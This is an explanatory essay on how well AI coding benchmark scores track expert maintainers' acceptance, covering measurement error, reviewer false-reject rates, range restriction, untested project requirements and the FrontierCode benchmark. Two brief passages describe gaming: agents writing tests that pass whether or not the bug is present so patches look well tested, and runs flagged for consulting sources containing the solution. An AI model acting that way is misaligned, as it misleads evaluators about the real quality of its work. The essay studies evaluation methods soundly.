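Medical researchers often mistook correlation for agreement, and Bland and Altman (1986) wrote *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* to correct this. Two methods correlate perfectly if their readings lie on any straight line, but they agree only if the readings are equal. Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94, yet the smaller meter could read about 80 litres a minute below the larger one or 76 above it, which was too much for clinical use. Correlation also rises with the range of the sample. It was 0.88 among people with low readings and 0.90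 among those with high ones, compared with 0.94 for everyone together. A benchmark study that includes very weak and very strong models will get a high correlation for the same reason.

They instead plotted the difference between the two methods against their average, which shows whether the gap depends on the level. The plot is a flat line for the grader that adds 20 points and slopes upwards for the one that doubles. Some evaluations of AI graders now check agreement separately from correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models as judges and found that 36 correlated strongly with human ratings, but only 27 also passed a test of agreement.

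### What each explanation predicts

The possible causes of the gap affect p and q differently. Random error in the test scores raises some models' scores and lowers others', so it makes the ranking less reliable but produces no lasting gap. Expert errors can produce one that grows with the score. For example, if experts mistakenly reject 32% of good work, as METR's human baseline might suggest, even flawless patches would have a gap of 0.32p. Dividing q by the human baseline would remove it. If experts also mistakenly accept bad work, that would narrow the gap.

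The tests omit some requirements, which keeps q, the ratio of expert acceptance to benchmark score, below 1. If models get no better at meeting those requirements, q stays constant and the gap widens as the score rises. If models learn to meet them, q rises and the gap may hold steady or shrink. Factors unrelated to the skill being tested (construct-irrelevant variance) can also raise the score without adding acceptable work, which widens the gap by the full increase. For example, if an agent's score rises this way from 50% to 60% while acceptance stays at 25%, the gap grows from 25 to 35 points and q falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

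Experts' standards can also change while the work stays the same. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates for agents' pull requests rose over time in some categories, such as user interfaces, and fell in others. It lists stricter review and harder-to-integrate changes as possible reasons for the falls. Changing standards probably don't explain METR's trend, because the same maintainers reviewed old and new models' patches in mixed batches.

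| Mechanism | Gap in points as scores rise | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in scores | No steady gap | Differences average out over more tasks and runs |
| Experts rejecting good work by mistake | Widens in proportion to the pass rate | Experts reject human work equally often |
| Omitted requirements, no progress on them | Widens, then levels off at 1 − q | Rejections cite faults that the tests cannot detect |
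| Omitted requirements, models learning them | Holds steady or narrows | q rises from model to model |
| Irrelevant variance that raises scores | Widens by the amount of the inflation | Scores drop on fresh tasks, but acceptance does not |
| Irrelevant variance that lowers scores | Narrows or changes sign | Experts accept work that failed the tests |
| Stricter expert standards | Widens even if scores stand still | Experts now reject old work that they once accepted |

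## Noise in the scores and in the experts' decisions

Random error in test scores and expert judgments weakens the correlation between them. When experts give yes-or-no judgments, error can also change the acceptance rate, so some of the gap METR measured could come from inconsistent reviewing.

### How error weakens a correlation

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random measurement error weakens correlations. Suppose each model's observed score is X = T + e, its true score plus an error, and its observed acceptance rate is Y = U + f. If the errors e and f are unrelated to the true values and to each other, as Spearman's result requires, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, but they increase both standard deviations. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so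 it shrinks.

By the definition of reliability, the standard deviation of the true scores is the observed one times the square root of the reliability. Making that substitution for both X and Y gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion).

Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, and acceptance rates based on only a few reviews per model have a reliability of 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.60. Even a perfect true correlation would be observed as about 0.67. A researcher who got 0.60 might think the benchmark missed much of what experts care about, even though most of the shortfall came from having too few reviews.

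Spearman's formula recovers the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, and people have disputed it from the start. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* describes the first dispute. The statistician Karl Pearson found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers for both physical and mental traits, and Spearman corrected the figure for mental ability to 0.8. Pearson called the formula "clearly wrong" because it could produce correlations above 1, which are impossible. Spearman blamed sampling error and advised treating any such value as 1. Another critic, William Brown, objected that measurement errors are not really random. Spearman replied that if errors on two tests were linked, perhaps because someone was ill on the day of both, the investigator needed a better experiment.

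Brown's objection matters for studies like METR's. The tests and the maintainers judged the same patches from the same runs, so an agent that was lucky on a run was probably lucky with both. Shared luck raises the observed correlation, and the formula would then overcorrect. Avoiding this would require separate sets of runs for the tests and the maintainers.

A corrected correlation is also little help to someone choosing a model, who has only the observed scores, which still contain errors. As Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, the correction does not improve the measures or their power to predict.

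### Why averages are more reliable than single decisions

Spearman and Brown each published a second formula in 1910, in adjacent articles. It gives the reliability of an average of n measurements when each one alone has reliability ρ:

reliability of the average = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Averaging more results gives a more reliable score, because a model's ability contributes equally to every result while independent errors partly cancel. In a sum of n results, the variance from ability grows with n², and the variance from errors grows only with n. Suppose a single pass or fail has a reliability of 0.05 as a measure of which model is better, because the outcome depends mostly on the task and on luck. An average over 95 tasks, the number in METR's study, then has a reliability of 0.83, and an average over 500 tasks has a reliability of 0.96.

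The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that increasing the number of observations does not restore a correlation weakened by noise. Adding more models therefore gives a researcher a more precise estimate of a correlation that is still too low. Only more tasks, runs or reviews for each model bring the estimate closer to the true correlation.

The errors also have to be independent of one another. If one unusually strict maintainer reviews everything, the strictness affects every decision and averaging doesn't remove it. Spearman called this kind of error "regular", as opposed to "accidental", and said his correction did not apply to it. A strict maintainer who treats all models alike lowers all their acceptance rates but doesn't necessarily change their order.

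### Errors in accept-or-reject decisions

A reviewer might rate the same patch 6, 7, 7 and 8 on four different days, on a scale from 1 to 9. If the patch's true quality is 7, the errors cancel and the average is correct. But if 7 is also the minimum for acceptance, the reviewer rejects a good patch on one day in four. The 8 doesn't make up for this, because a 7 would also have been accepted. The same errors would give a patch with a true quality of 6 ratings of 5, 6, 6 and 7, so the reviewer would wrongly accept it on one day in four.

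Let t be the share of work that is truly acceptable, a the *false-accept rate* (the share of bad work that reviewers accept) and b the *false-reject rate* (the share of good work that they reject). Reviewers accept a share 1 − b of the good work and a share a of the rest, so

observed rate = (1 − b)t + a(1 − t) = a + (1 − a − b)t.

If experts accept 10% of the work they should reject (a = 0.1) and reject 20% of the work they should accept (b = 0.2), a true acceptance rate of 20% appears as 24% and a true rate of 60% appears as 52%. A 40-point improvement then looks like 28 points. Noisy experts can therefore make acceptance seem to improve more slowly than it does, even if their error rates never change.

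Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote short answers to science questions and had an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each answer against a list of ten claims. Zhu built the answers from those claims, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge credited 10.4% of the absent claims and missed only 0.1% of those present. The answers contained 55% of the claims on average, so the formula predicts that the judge would find about 60%, and it did. Fewer than 5% of its verdicts were wrong, but nearly all the errors credited absent claims, so few cancelled out.

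If a and b are known, the true rate is t = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) takes this equation from medical screening, where doctors use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The division can magnify errors in the observed rate. If reviewers accept 90% of good work and 70% of bad work, the denominator is 0.2, and any such error becomes five times as large. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Measuring and correcting the judge's errors would have needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers by hand in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even though the calculation favored the judge by leaving out some of the labeling work.

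### Dividing by the human baseline

Maintainers accepted 68% of even the human work that the projects had already merged, a raw gap of 32 points from 100%. They accepted about 37% of the agents' test-passing patches, a raw gap of about 63 points.

When METR divides a model's acceptance rate by 0.68, it is using the formula and assuming that all the human patches were good, which makes the false-reject rate 0.32, and that maintainers never accept bad work. An observed rate of 34% then becomes 50%. If maintainers instead accept 10% of bad work, the corrected rate is (0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.32), or 41%.

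The assumption of zero false accepts may not hold. If a maintainer's impressions vary enough that they reject a third of patches slightly above the bar, they should also accept roughly a third of patches equally far below it, though they would rarely accept patches well below it. The only direct evidence is the 1 issue in 27 where maintainers accepted a patch that had failed the tests. That suggests a false-accept rate of about 4%, but with so few issues it could be as high as 19%. Code that fails its tests is probably easier to reject than code that works but has a subtle fault.

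The table shows the gap when several false-accept rates are applied to the agents' test-passing patches and the false-reject rate stays at 0.32. The gaps are calculated from METR's published totals, so the first is slightly above the 24.2 points METR reports.

| False-accept rate | Share of passing patches that are truly acceptable | Average gap across all tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 25 |
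| 0.05 | 52% | 27 |
| 0.10 | 47% | 29 |
| 0.20 | 36% | 36 |

METR's adjustment gives the smallest gap of the four. At a false-accept rate of 0.20, the two kinds of error roughly cancel, and the corrected gap is close to the raw 34.9 points. The trend changes less. With a false-accept rate of 0.10, the gap would widen by about 11 points a year instead of 9.6.

The baseline has a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 81%. Dividing by the lower figure gives an average gap of about 18 points, and dividing by the higher one gives about 30. This uncertainty is larger than that from all the sources included in METR's standard error of 2.7 points.

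### Were the rejections of human patches mistakes?

METR attributes the 32% to subjectivity in "the last mile" of acceptance. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, and most of the patches met METR's softer criterion. Few looked bad to the maintainers, so a different reviewer, or the same one in a slightly different mood, might have decided many of the cases differently.

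Some rejections could still have been justified. A project may merge a patch with a known flaw because a release is due or someone has promised to fix it later. The maintainers were also reading old code without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and may have held it to current standards.

The difference affects what METR's adjusted figure means. Suppose that only 84% of the human patches were truly acceptable and that maintainers mistakenly rejected 19% of good work, which also yields a baseline of 68%. A model with an observed rate of 34% would then have a true rate of 42%. That is half the human rate, so METR's adjusted figure of 50% is still correct as a comparison with human work. But it overestimates how much of the model's work is usable, and the average gap between test scores and true acceptance would be about 30 points.

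If two maintainers independently reviewed the same human patches and rejected mostly different ones, the rejections would look like noise, but if they rejected the same ones for the same reasons, the faults would probably be real. METR had two maintainers for scikit-learn, but it split the patches between them at random, so each patch got only one verdict.

### When the models are too alike to rank

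Correlations also shrink when the models in a study resemble one another, an effect called *range restriction*. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.9 with expert acceptance across models of every quality. The scores then account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in acceptance, and other influences account for 19%. Now keep only the frontier models, and suppose their scores spread 0.3 times as widely. The variance that the scores explain falls to 0.3² × 81, or 7.3, while the other influences still contribute 19. The scores now explain 7.3 / 26.3, or 28%, of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.53. For a correlation r and a relative spread u, the general formula is

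restricted correlation = ur / √(1 + (u² − 1)r²).

The tests and the experts are the same as before. Each additional point of test score still corresponds to the same increase in expert acceptance, but the models' scores are now closer together.

The pass rates of METR's five models have a standard deviation of 14 points, but only 5 without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest and weakest. The narrower spread alone would reduce a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.6. Chance error in a single pass rate on 95 issues is also about 5 points, although the models share some of it because they attempted the same issues. Ranking the four newer models by these scores is therefore risky.

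Reliability falls for the same reason. A benchmark with a true variance of 90 and an error variance of 10 has a reliability of 0.9. If the true scores of frontier models have a standard deviation 0.3 times as large, their variance falls to 8.1 while the error variance stays at 10, so the reliability falls to 0.45.

Zhu shows how this can mislead people who evaluate AI judges. KR-20, a common statistic, estimates reliability from a single test by checking how consistently its items agree. Claude Haiku's verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223, which makes it look like an unreliable judge, but the low figure came mainly from the set of answers. Even the correct verdicts had a KR-20 of only 0.5231. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate fixed at Claude Haiku's, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality.

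Two other statistics had a similar fault. Both can be mistaken for the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is right, but both were well below 1 even when the verdicts contained no errors. The *dependability index* was 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the pass mark, and *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* was 0.75 to 0.85. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and counts the chance variation in that sample as error. Zhu tested one judge on artificial answers to a handful of questions, so the exact values won't carry over to other data. But on any data, a judge's error rate can be measured only by comparing its verdicts with correct ones.

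### Noisy workers and biased judges

Random error and bias are easiest to tell apart in a large dataset. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used 45,796 ratings that American workers gave to AI responses on tasks from their own occupations, such as summarising legal cases. A rating of 7 out of 9 meant a manager could use the response without edits. The study compared 33 combinations of AI model and prompt with the workers on 4,501 of these ratings.

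Most of the judges predicted which responses workers preferred somewhat better than chance. When two responses to the same task had different worker ratings, 25 of the 33 judges put them in the right order at least 60% of the time (with half credit for a tie), and the best reached 66%. These results are modest, since a simple statistical model trained on the words in the responses reached 64%.

The judges' acceptance rates, however, ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave nearly every response the same rating. Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. GPT-OSS-120B's average rating was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of the responses, about 17 percentage points more than the workers did, because its ratings clustered near the pass mark.

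The workers' ratings were very noisy. When Lyu and Thompson randomly split the workers in each occupation into two halves, the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.049 across occupations. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full group. Even a flawless judge could reach a correlation of only √0.093, or about 0.30, with the workers' averages, by Spearman's formula. The averages for broad job families, which pool far more ratings, had a reliability of 0.73.

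One of the judges had a correlation of 0.25 with the workers' averages across occupations, which is rather good given a ceiling of 0.30. But that ceiling is a rough estimate. The confidence interval for the reliability of 0.049 runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which puts the ceiling anywhere between 0.14 and 0.40 and the corrected correlation between 0.64 and 1.8. Correlations can't exceed 1, so Pearson's complaint about impossible correlations still applies when reliability is this low.

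The differences in average ratings are much more certain. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the responses an average of 3.23 points lower than the workers did, with a 95% interval from 3.11 to 3.36. Random errors in the workers' ratings would mostly cancel over thousands of responses, so they can't account for a difference of three points. The data show that the model and the workers used the scale differently, but not which was right, because each response had only one human rating and the workers may have been too generous.

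A judge that agrees well with people can still have such a bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which, for many measures of agreement, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that significance tests compare a difference with the random scatter around it. A very consistent judge's scores have little scatter, so even a small bias can look like a real effect. Arawjo recommends having people label a sample and using those labels to correct the judge's results.

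### A dispute over corrections in hiring

Personnel psychologists have corrected for noise and range restriction for decades. They want to know how well a hiring test predicts performance among all applicants, but they have performance ratings only for the people who were hired. Those people's test scores usually cover a narrower range, and the ratings contain error, so they adjust the observed correlation upwards for both.

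In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the field had greatly overcorrected for range restriction. The correction requires the spread of scores among all applicants, which studies of current employees usually don't have, so reviewers of the literature borrowed a correction from studies of applicants.

In some of those applicant studies, the employer had used the test to decide whom to hire. Hiring the top half reduces the standard deviation of the scores to 0.60 of its original value, so the correction multiplies the correlation by 1.67. Most current employees had got their jobs another way, such as through an interview. If interview results correlate at 0.5 or less with the test and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, the standard deviation stays at or above 0.90 of its original value, and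 the proper correction is generally under 10%. With more cautious corrections, the estimated validity of most of the leading selection methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had made the same mistake in their own research and taught it to their students.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged this reasoning in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. According to *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, a response from Sackett's side, the two sides disagreed mainly about how likely current employees are to have a much narrower range of scores. Two other critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, argued that cognitive tests show similar uncorrected correlations in both kinds of study, which would imply similar restriction in both. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower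 estimates but called any use of corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice".

Both sides use the same formula but disagree about a quantity that most of the original studies never recorded. METR's adjustment has a similar weakness. It applies a rejection rate from finished human patches to agents' first attempts, where the rate of mistaken rejections could be different. For instance, a maintainer might be quicker to reject good code written in an unfamiliar style. The safest course is to publish the raw acceptance rate next to the corrected one and show how the result changes with the assumed error rates.

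### How much of the gap could be noise

If noise explained METR's whole gap, every agent patch that passed the tests would have to be good, and the maintainers would have to have rejected 63% of them by mistake. The same maintainers rejected only 32% of the human patches. If the reviews were independent, this 31-point difference is about four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

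Under METR's assumptions, mistaken rejections account for 10.7 of the 34.9 points in the raw gap. They would account for about half of the gap if the baseline were at the lower end of its confidence interval. Their share is smaller, and could be close to zero, if maintainers also accept a fair amount of bad work or if they were right to reject some of the human patches.

Noise explains inconsistent rankings much better than it explains why benchmark scores stay ahead of expert judgment. Among frontier models with similar scores, we should expect a weak correlation between test scores and expert judgments even if both measured exactly the same skill.

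## Requirements that the tests leave out

Omitted requirements probably account for much of the gap between benchmark scores and expert judgment that noise doesn't explain. Maintainers merge a patch only if it meets all of a project's requirements, but a test suite checks only some of them. This incomplete coverage, known as construct underrepresentation, makes scores more misleading for patches than for school exams, because one unmet requirement can be enough for maintainers to reject a patch, while a weak answer on one exam topic loses only a few marks.

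### How small omissions add up

Suppose a project has four requirements that its tests don't check: documentation, useful new tests, the project's formatting rules and reuse of existing functions. An agent meets each of them in 85% of the patches that pass. If the failures are unrelated, the share of passing patches that meet all four is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52.

Maintainers would accept just over half of the passing patches, even though the agent does fairly well on each requirement. That is close to the adjusted acceptance rate of about 55% in METR's study, but many other combinations would give a similar result, such as ten requirements that the agent meets 94% of the time each.

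The faults are probably related, because a careless run may leave out both the documentation and the tests. The share of passing patches that are acceptable would be 85% if all four faults always occurred in the same patches, and 40% if no patch had more than one.

Adding checks to the test suite closes the gap slowly. If the suite in the example also checked documentation, the score would drop to 85% of its old value, and the share of passing patches that maintainers could accept would rise from 52% to 61%. A second check would raise that share to 72% and a third to 85%. None of these checks would change the amount of usable work. Improving the agent would have a larger effect. If it met each requirement 95% of the time, maintainers could accept 81% of its passing patches without any new checks.

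Real results show the same multiplication. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a benchmark from the coding platform Replit, had agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. Another agent then tested the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans, and a build passed only if it passed all of its plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The average product has 32 plans, so if failures were independent, a 98% pass rate would produce a fully working product about 52% of the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). The best result is higher, perhaps because failures cluster in the same builds, though rounding in the 98% could explain part of the difference.

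Because the pass rates on individual plans multiply, a gap like this can also close quickly. Across three releases of one model family, the success rate on ViBench's public products rose from 3% to 53%. With 32 independent plans per product, raising the pass rate on each plan from about 90% to 98% would produce that increase. The benchmark's strict criterion is still automated, and it checks whether a product works, not whether an expert would accept the code.

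### Why tests miss them

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of patches that passed every functional check but broke a project's rules. In one, an agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash was asked to extend a function that groups items in Jinja, a Python library that produces text from templates. The agent changed the function, added tests and updated the function's description in the code, and the patch passed all 171 checks. But the agent didn't add an entry to the changelog, the file where the project lists its changes. Jinja's contributor guide requires an entry, though the task description didn't mention it.

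The other patch was for tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units that language models process. Some text contains half of a two-part character code, which tiktoken's encoder cannot accept, so the existing code repairs the text and tries again. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks, but its code called the encoder without the repair. The patch passed all 18 checks. The task description asked for the repair in ordinary encoding but didn't mention it for chunks, so the agent would have had to infer from the existing code that chunks needed it too.

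Someone who anticipated either fault could write a test to catch it. Design rules are harder to test. According to *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), projects' design rules are often scattered across review comments, with several mixed together in a single comment. Different code structures can also satisfy the same rule, so a grader has to interpret the code rather than just run it.

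Test writers can still cover some of the requirements that functional tests leave out. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), an AI agent builds each task by planting a bug in a project and writing two repairs for it. Both repairs pass the functional tests, but one breaks a constraint. The task enters the benchmark only if that repair fails a separate test for the constraint and the other repair passes it.

### FrontierCode's attempt to put them back

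FrontierCode goes further and is designed to automate a maintainer's whole decision. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers created its 150 tasks from projects they maintain, and Lu and colleagues report that each task took over 40 hours. The grader checks six aspects of a patch.

| Requirement | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
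| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the names and wording in the patch |
| It doesn't break existing features | Commands that must run without an error |
| It meets the project's build and formatting rules | Commands that must run without an error |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | They must fail on the old code |
| It changes only what it needs to | Limits on which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model's review |
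| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model scores it against a written criterion, and the score must reach a threshold |

Requiring the agent's tests to fail on the old code exposes a fault that ordinary grading overlooks. An agent can write a test that passes whether or not the bug is present. Such a test makes the patch look well tested but would not catch the bug if it returned.

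The maintainers divided the criteria into *blockers*, which would stop a merge if unmet, and *non-blockers*, which affect quality but might not stop a merge. A patch passes if it meets every blocker and scores zero otherwise. A passing patch's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Missed blockers account for most of the lost points. On the full set of tasks, Cognition reported a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. The model therefore lost about 42 points to missed blockers and only about 4 to other faults in the patches that passed. METR's result was similar, as most of the gap remained when it used a softer criterion that excused minor flaws.

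In one task, the blocker was a small detail. The task was to add a function, LOG_WARNING, for all the warnings that a C++ program prints from many places in its code. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. The maintainer wanted every line of a multi-line warning to go through the function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and the rest directly to standard error.

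Both versions print the same text, so no test of the output could distinguish them. The difference would matter if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, because the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. A reviewer who knows the project can foresee this, though another reviewer might have merged the patch and tidied it up afterwards.

Each task's author also tested the grading criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately lazy solution, and then trying to write a correct solution that the grader would fail. The author also had to write four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out from 0 to 100%.

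### What happened to the scores

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version of Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (a set called Main) and 51.8% on all 150. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on Main. The two Main scores are 20 points and less than five months apart, but they come from different grading rules, because Cognition had replaced the first version with version 1.1 in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised version gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution, a rule that by itself could only lower scores.

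Two Cognition announcements, *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) and *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), give scores only on version 1.1. The table pairs an earlier and a later model from each of four developers.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | SWE-1.7: 42.0% | SWE-2: 50.0% | +8.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 47.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 53.3% | +5.8 |
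| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: 50.9% | Claude Opus 5.5: 54.6% | +3.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6: 48.0% | Grok 4.7: 47.6% | −0.4 |

Scores improved for three of the four developers, though with 100 tasks the smaller changes could be due to chance. According to Epoch AI, the models also ran in different *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. A difference of a few points may therefore partly reflect the harness.

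The scores themselves are more informative than these small rises. A passing patch can earn at most full marks, so a model's pass rate is at least as high as its score. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore cleared every blocker in more than half of its attempts at the 100 hardest tasks. Requirements that ordinary tests omit are not a permanent barrier to agents.

The scores would also rise if models simply wrote working code more often, so the rise doesn't show that agents are getting better at those requirements in particular. Senior SWE-Bench provides better evidence that they are, because newer models' working code passes Snorkel AI's quality checks more often than older models' did.

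### Why version 2.0 starts a new series

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines. The tasks include security fixes and performance work. The same eight models scored lower on version 2.0, some much lower.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
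|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The models had not changed, so the drops come from the tasks and the grading. Because the drops range from 9 to more than 26 points, no single correction converts scores on one version into scores on the other. Kimi K2.6 scored 16% on the first version's Main set, and its successor, Kimi K3, scored 17.7% on version 2.0. A reader who compared those scores directly would conclude that Kimi had barely improved.

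The extra blockers could explain the two smallest drops. If the new blockers were as hard as the old ones and failures were independent, 43% more of them would turn a success rate s into s^1.43. Claude Opus 5.5 would fall from 54.6% to about 42%, and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to about 41%, both slightly below the actual scores. Kimi K3 would fall from 44.2% to about 31%, far above its actual 17.7%. This calculation is rough because the scores also include non-blockers, but it suggests the weaker models had particular trouble with the larger tasks or the new kinds of requirement.

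The new requirements include what Cognition calls "thoroughness" criteria, which cover things an agent should be able to infer without being told. For example, a request may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part. A patch that fixes only the reported case does not meet the criterion.

Other benchmarks avoid such guesswork by stating nearly every requirement. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists which features to leave out and describes the hidden tests, which check that the results match those of NetworkX 3.4.2 and that the code runs at least 5,000 times faster on a set of test cases. Missing instructions wouldn't explain an agent's failure on this task, but few maintainers write requests this detailed.

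Grading unstated requirements is more realistic but easier to get wrong. A competent engineer would look for the same bug elsewhere, but nobody could guess the exact function name that a hidden test requires. Whether a thoroughness criterion is fair depends on what its author thinks a good contributor should work out alone, and two maintainers of the same project could disagree about that.

### How far to trust the benchmark

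FrontierCode's score is itself a proxy. Lu and colleagues write that the maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies their criteria, but the evidence for this is an analysis of agents' runs. Unlike METR, they report no blind review of whole patches in the announcement, so the share of passing patches that maintainers would accept is unknown. Cognition also advertises "higher mergeability standards" in version 2.0, which suggests that the first criteria missed some of what the maintainers cared about.

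The announcement also gives the same 81% figure for two different results. It first says that FrontierCode has an 81% lower *false positive* rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, meaning that it passes fewer bad patches. Later it says that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, and misclassifications would also include good patches that are wrongly failed. Suppose a benchmark wrongly passes 10 patches in every 100 and wrongly fails another 10. Cutting only the wrong passes by 81% would leave about 12 errors, while cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 4. The difference matters because wrong passes widen the gap between scores and acceptance, while wrong failures narrow it.

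Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin and trains its own coding models, and it promoted SWE-2 by pointing out that it came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at 64% lower cost. Cognition also has ties to other developers whose models it ranks. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's Silas Alberti, a co-author of the benchmark, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model worth trusting to run overnight.

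Keeping the tasks private makes the conflict harder to assess. It stops other developers from training on the answers, but outsiders can't check whether the blockers are reasonable or favor some models. Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent replication. However, Cognition published a table in which its own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. SWE-2 lost about as many points as Kimi K3, the model it was built from, so the table shows no sign that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older version.

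### Unable to meet the standards, or never told?

An agent that leaves out a changelog entry may not know that the project requires one, or it may be unable to follow the rule. The project can fix the first problem by writing the rule down, but fixing the second requires a better model.

People usually learn a project's rules from reviewers' comments on their early contributions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) points out that agents often start a task without that feedback, so some projects now include instructions for them in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), none of the SWE-bench projects maintain an AGENTS.md file. The agents in METR's study worked on three of those projects, and missing instructions may have caused some of the agents' faults.

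An experiment on AI judges shows how much instructions can matter. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) studied the quality of the sources chatbots cite when answering questions about the news. They interviewed experts about how they judge sources, turned the experts' reasoning into written standards, and used Claude Code to build an AI judge that applies them. For comparison, they had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each devise a rubric from a short task description and some examples, without seeing any expert verdicts.

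The researchers then used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each judge spotted the sources that experts considered bad. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge with expert guidance reached 0.79, compared with 0.03 for Claude Code alone and 0.30 for Codex. Its ranking of sources was also closer to the experts', with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.27 for Claude Code and 0.59 for Codex.

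Claude Code could evidently apply the experts' standards but could not work them out alone. The comparison was somewhat uneven, however, because the researchers refined the guided judge repeatedly against experts' verdicts but revised the other two only once, without any verdicts. The written standards may therefore not explain all of the guided judge's advantage. Even the guided judge's ratings had only a 0.37 correlation with the experts' on the sourcing of whole responses. The study comes from Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, and it concerns news sources rather than code. Recognising a fault is also easier than avoiding it, so a coding agent with the same guidance might improve less.

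He and colleagues ran a closer test with coding agents, using three models on 121 tasks. Their system, RepoNorm, searches a project's documents and code for rules, checks them against the evidence, and gives the agent a list. Compliance with contribution requirements, such as changelog entries, rose by 32% to 45% relative to agents without the list. Compliance with all the rules together rose by 7% to 11%.

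But the share of patches that succeeded on both function and rules rose by only 0.8 to 5 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. One reason may be that a patch with a newly added changelog entry still fails if it breaks another rule. Also, about 14% of the rules sampled from the list were wrong. With 121 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points.

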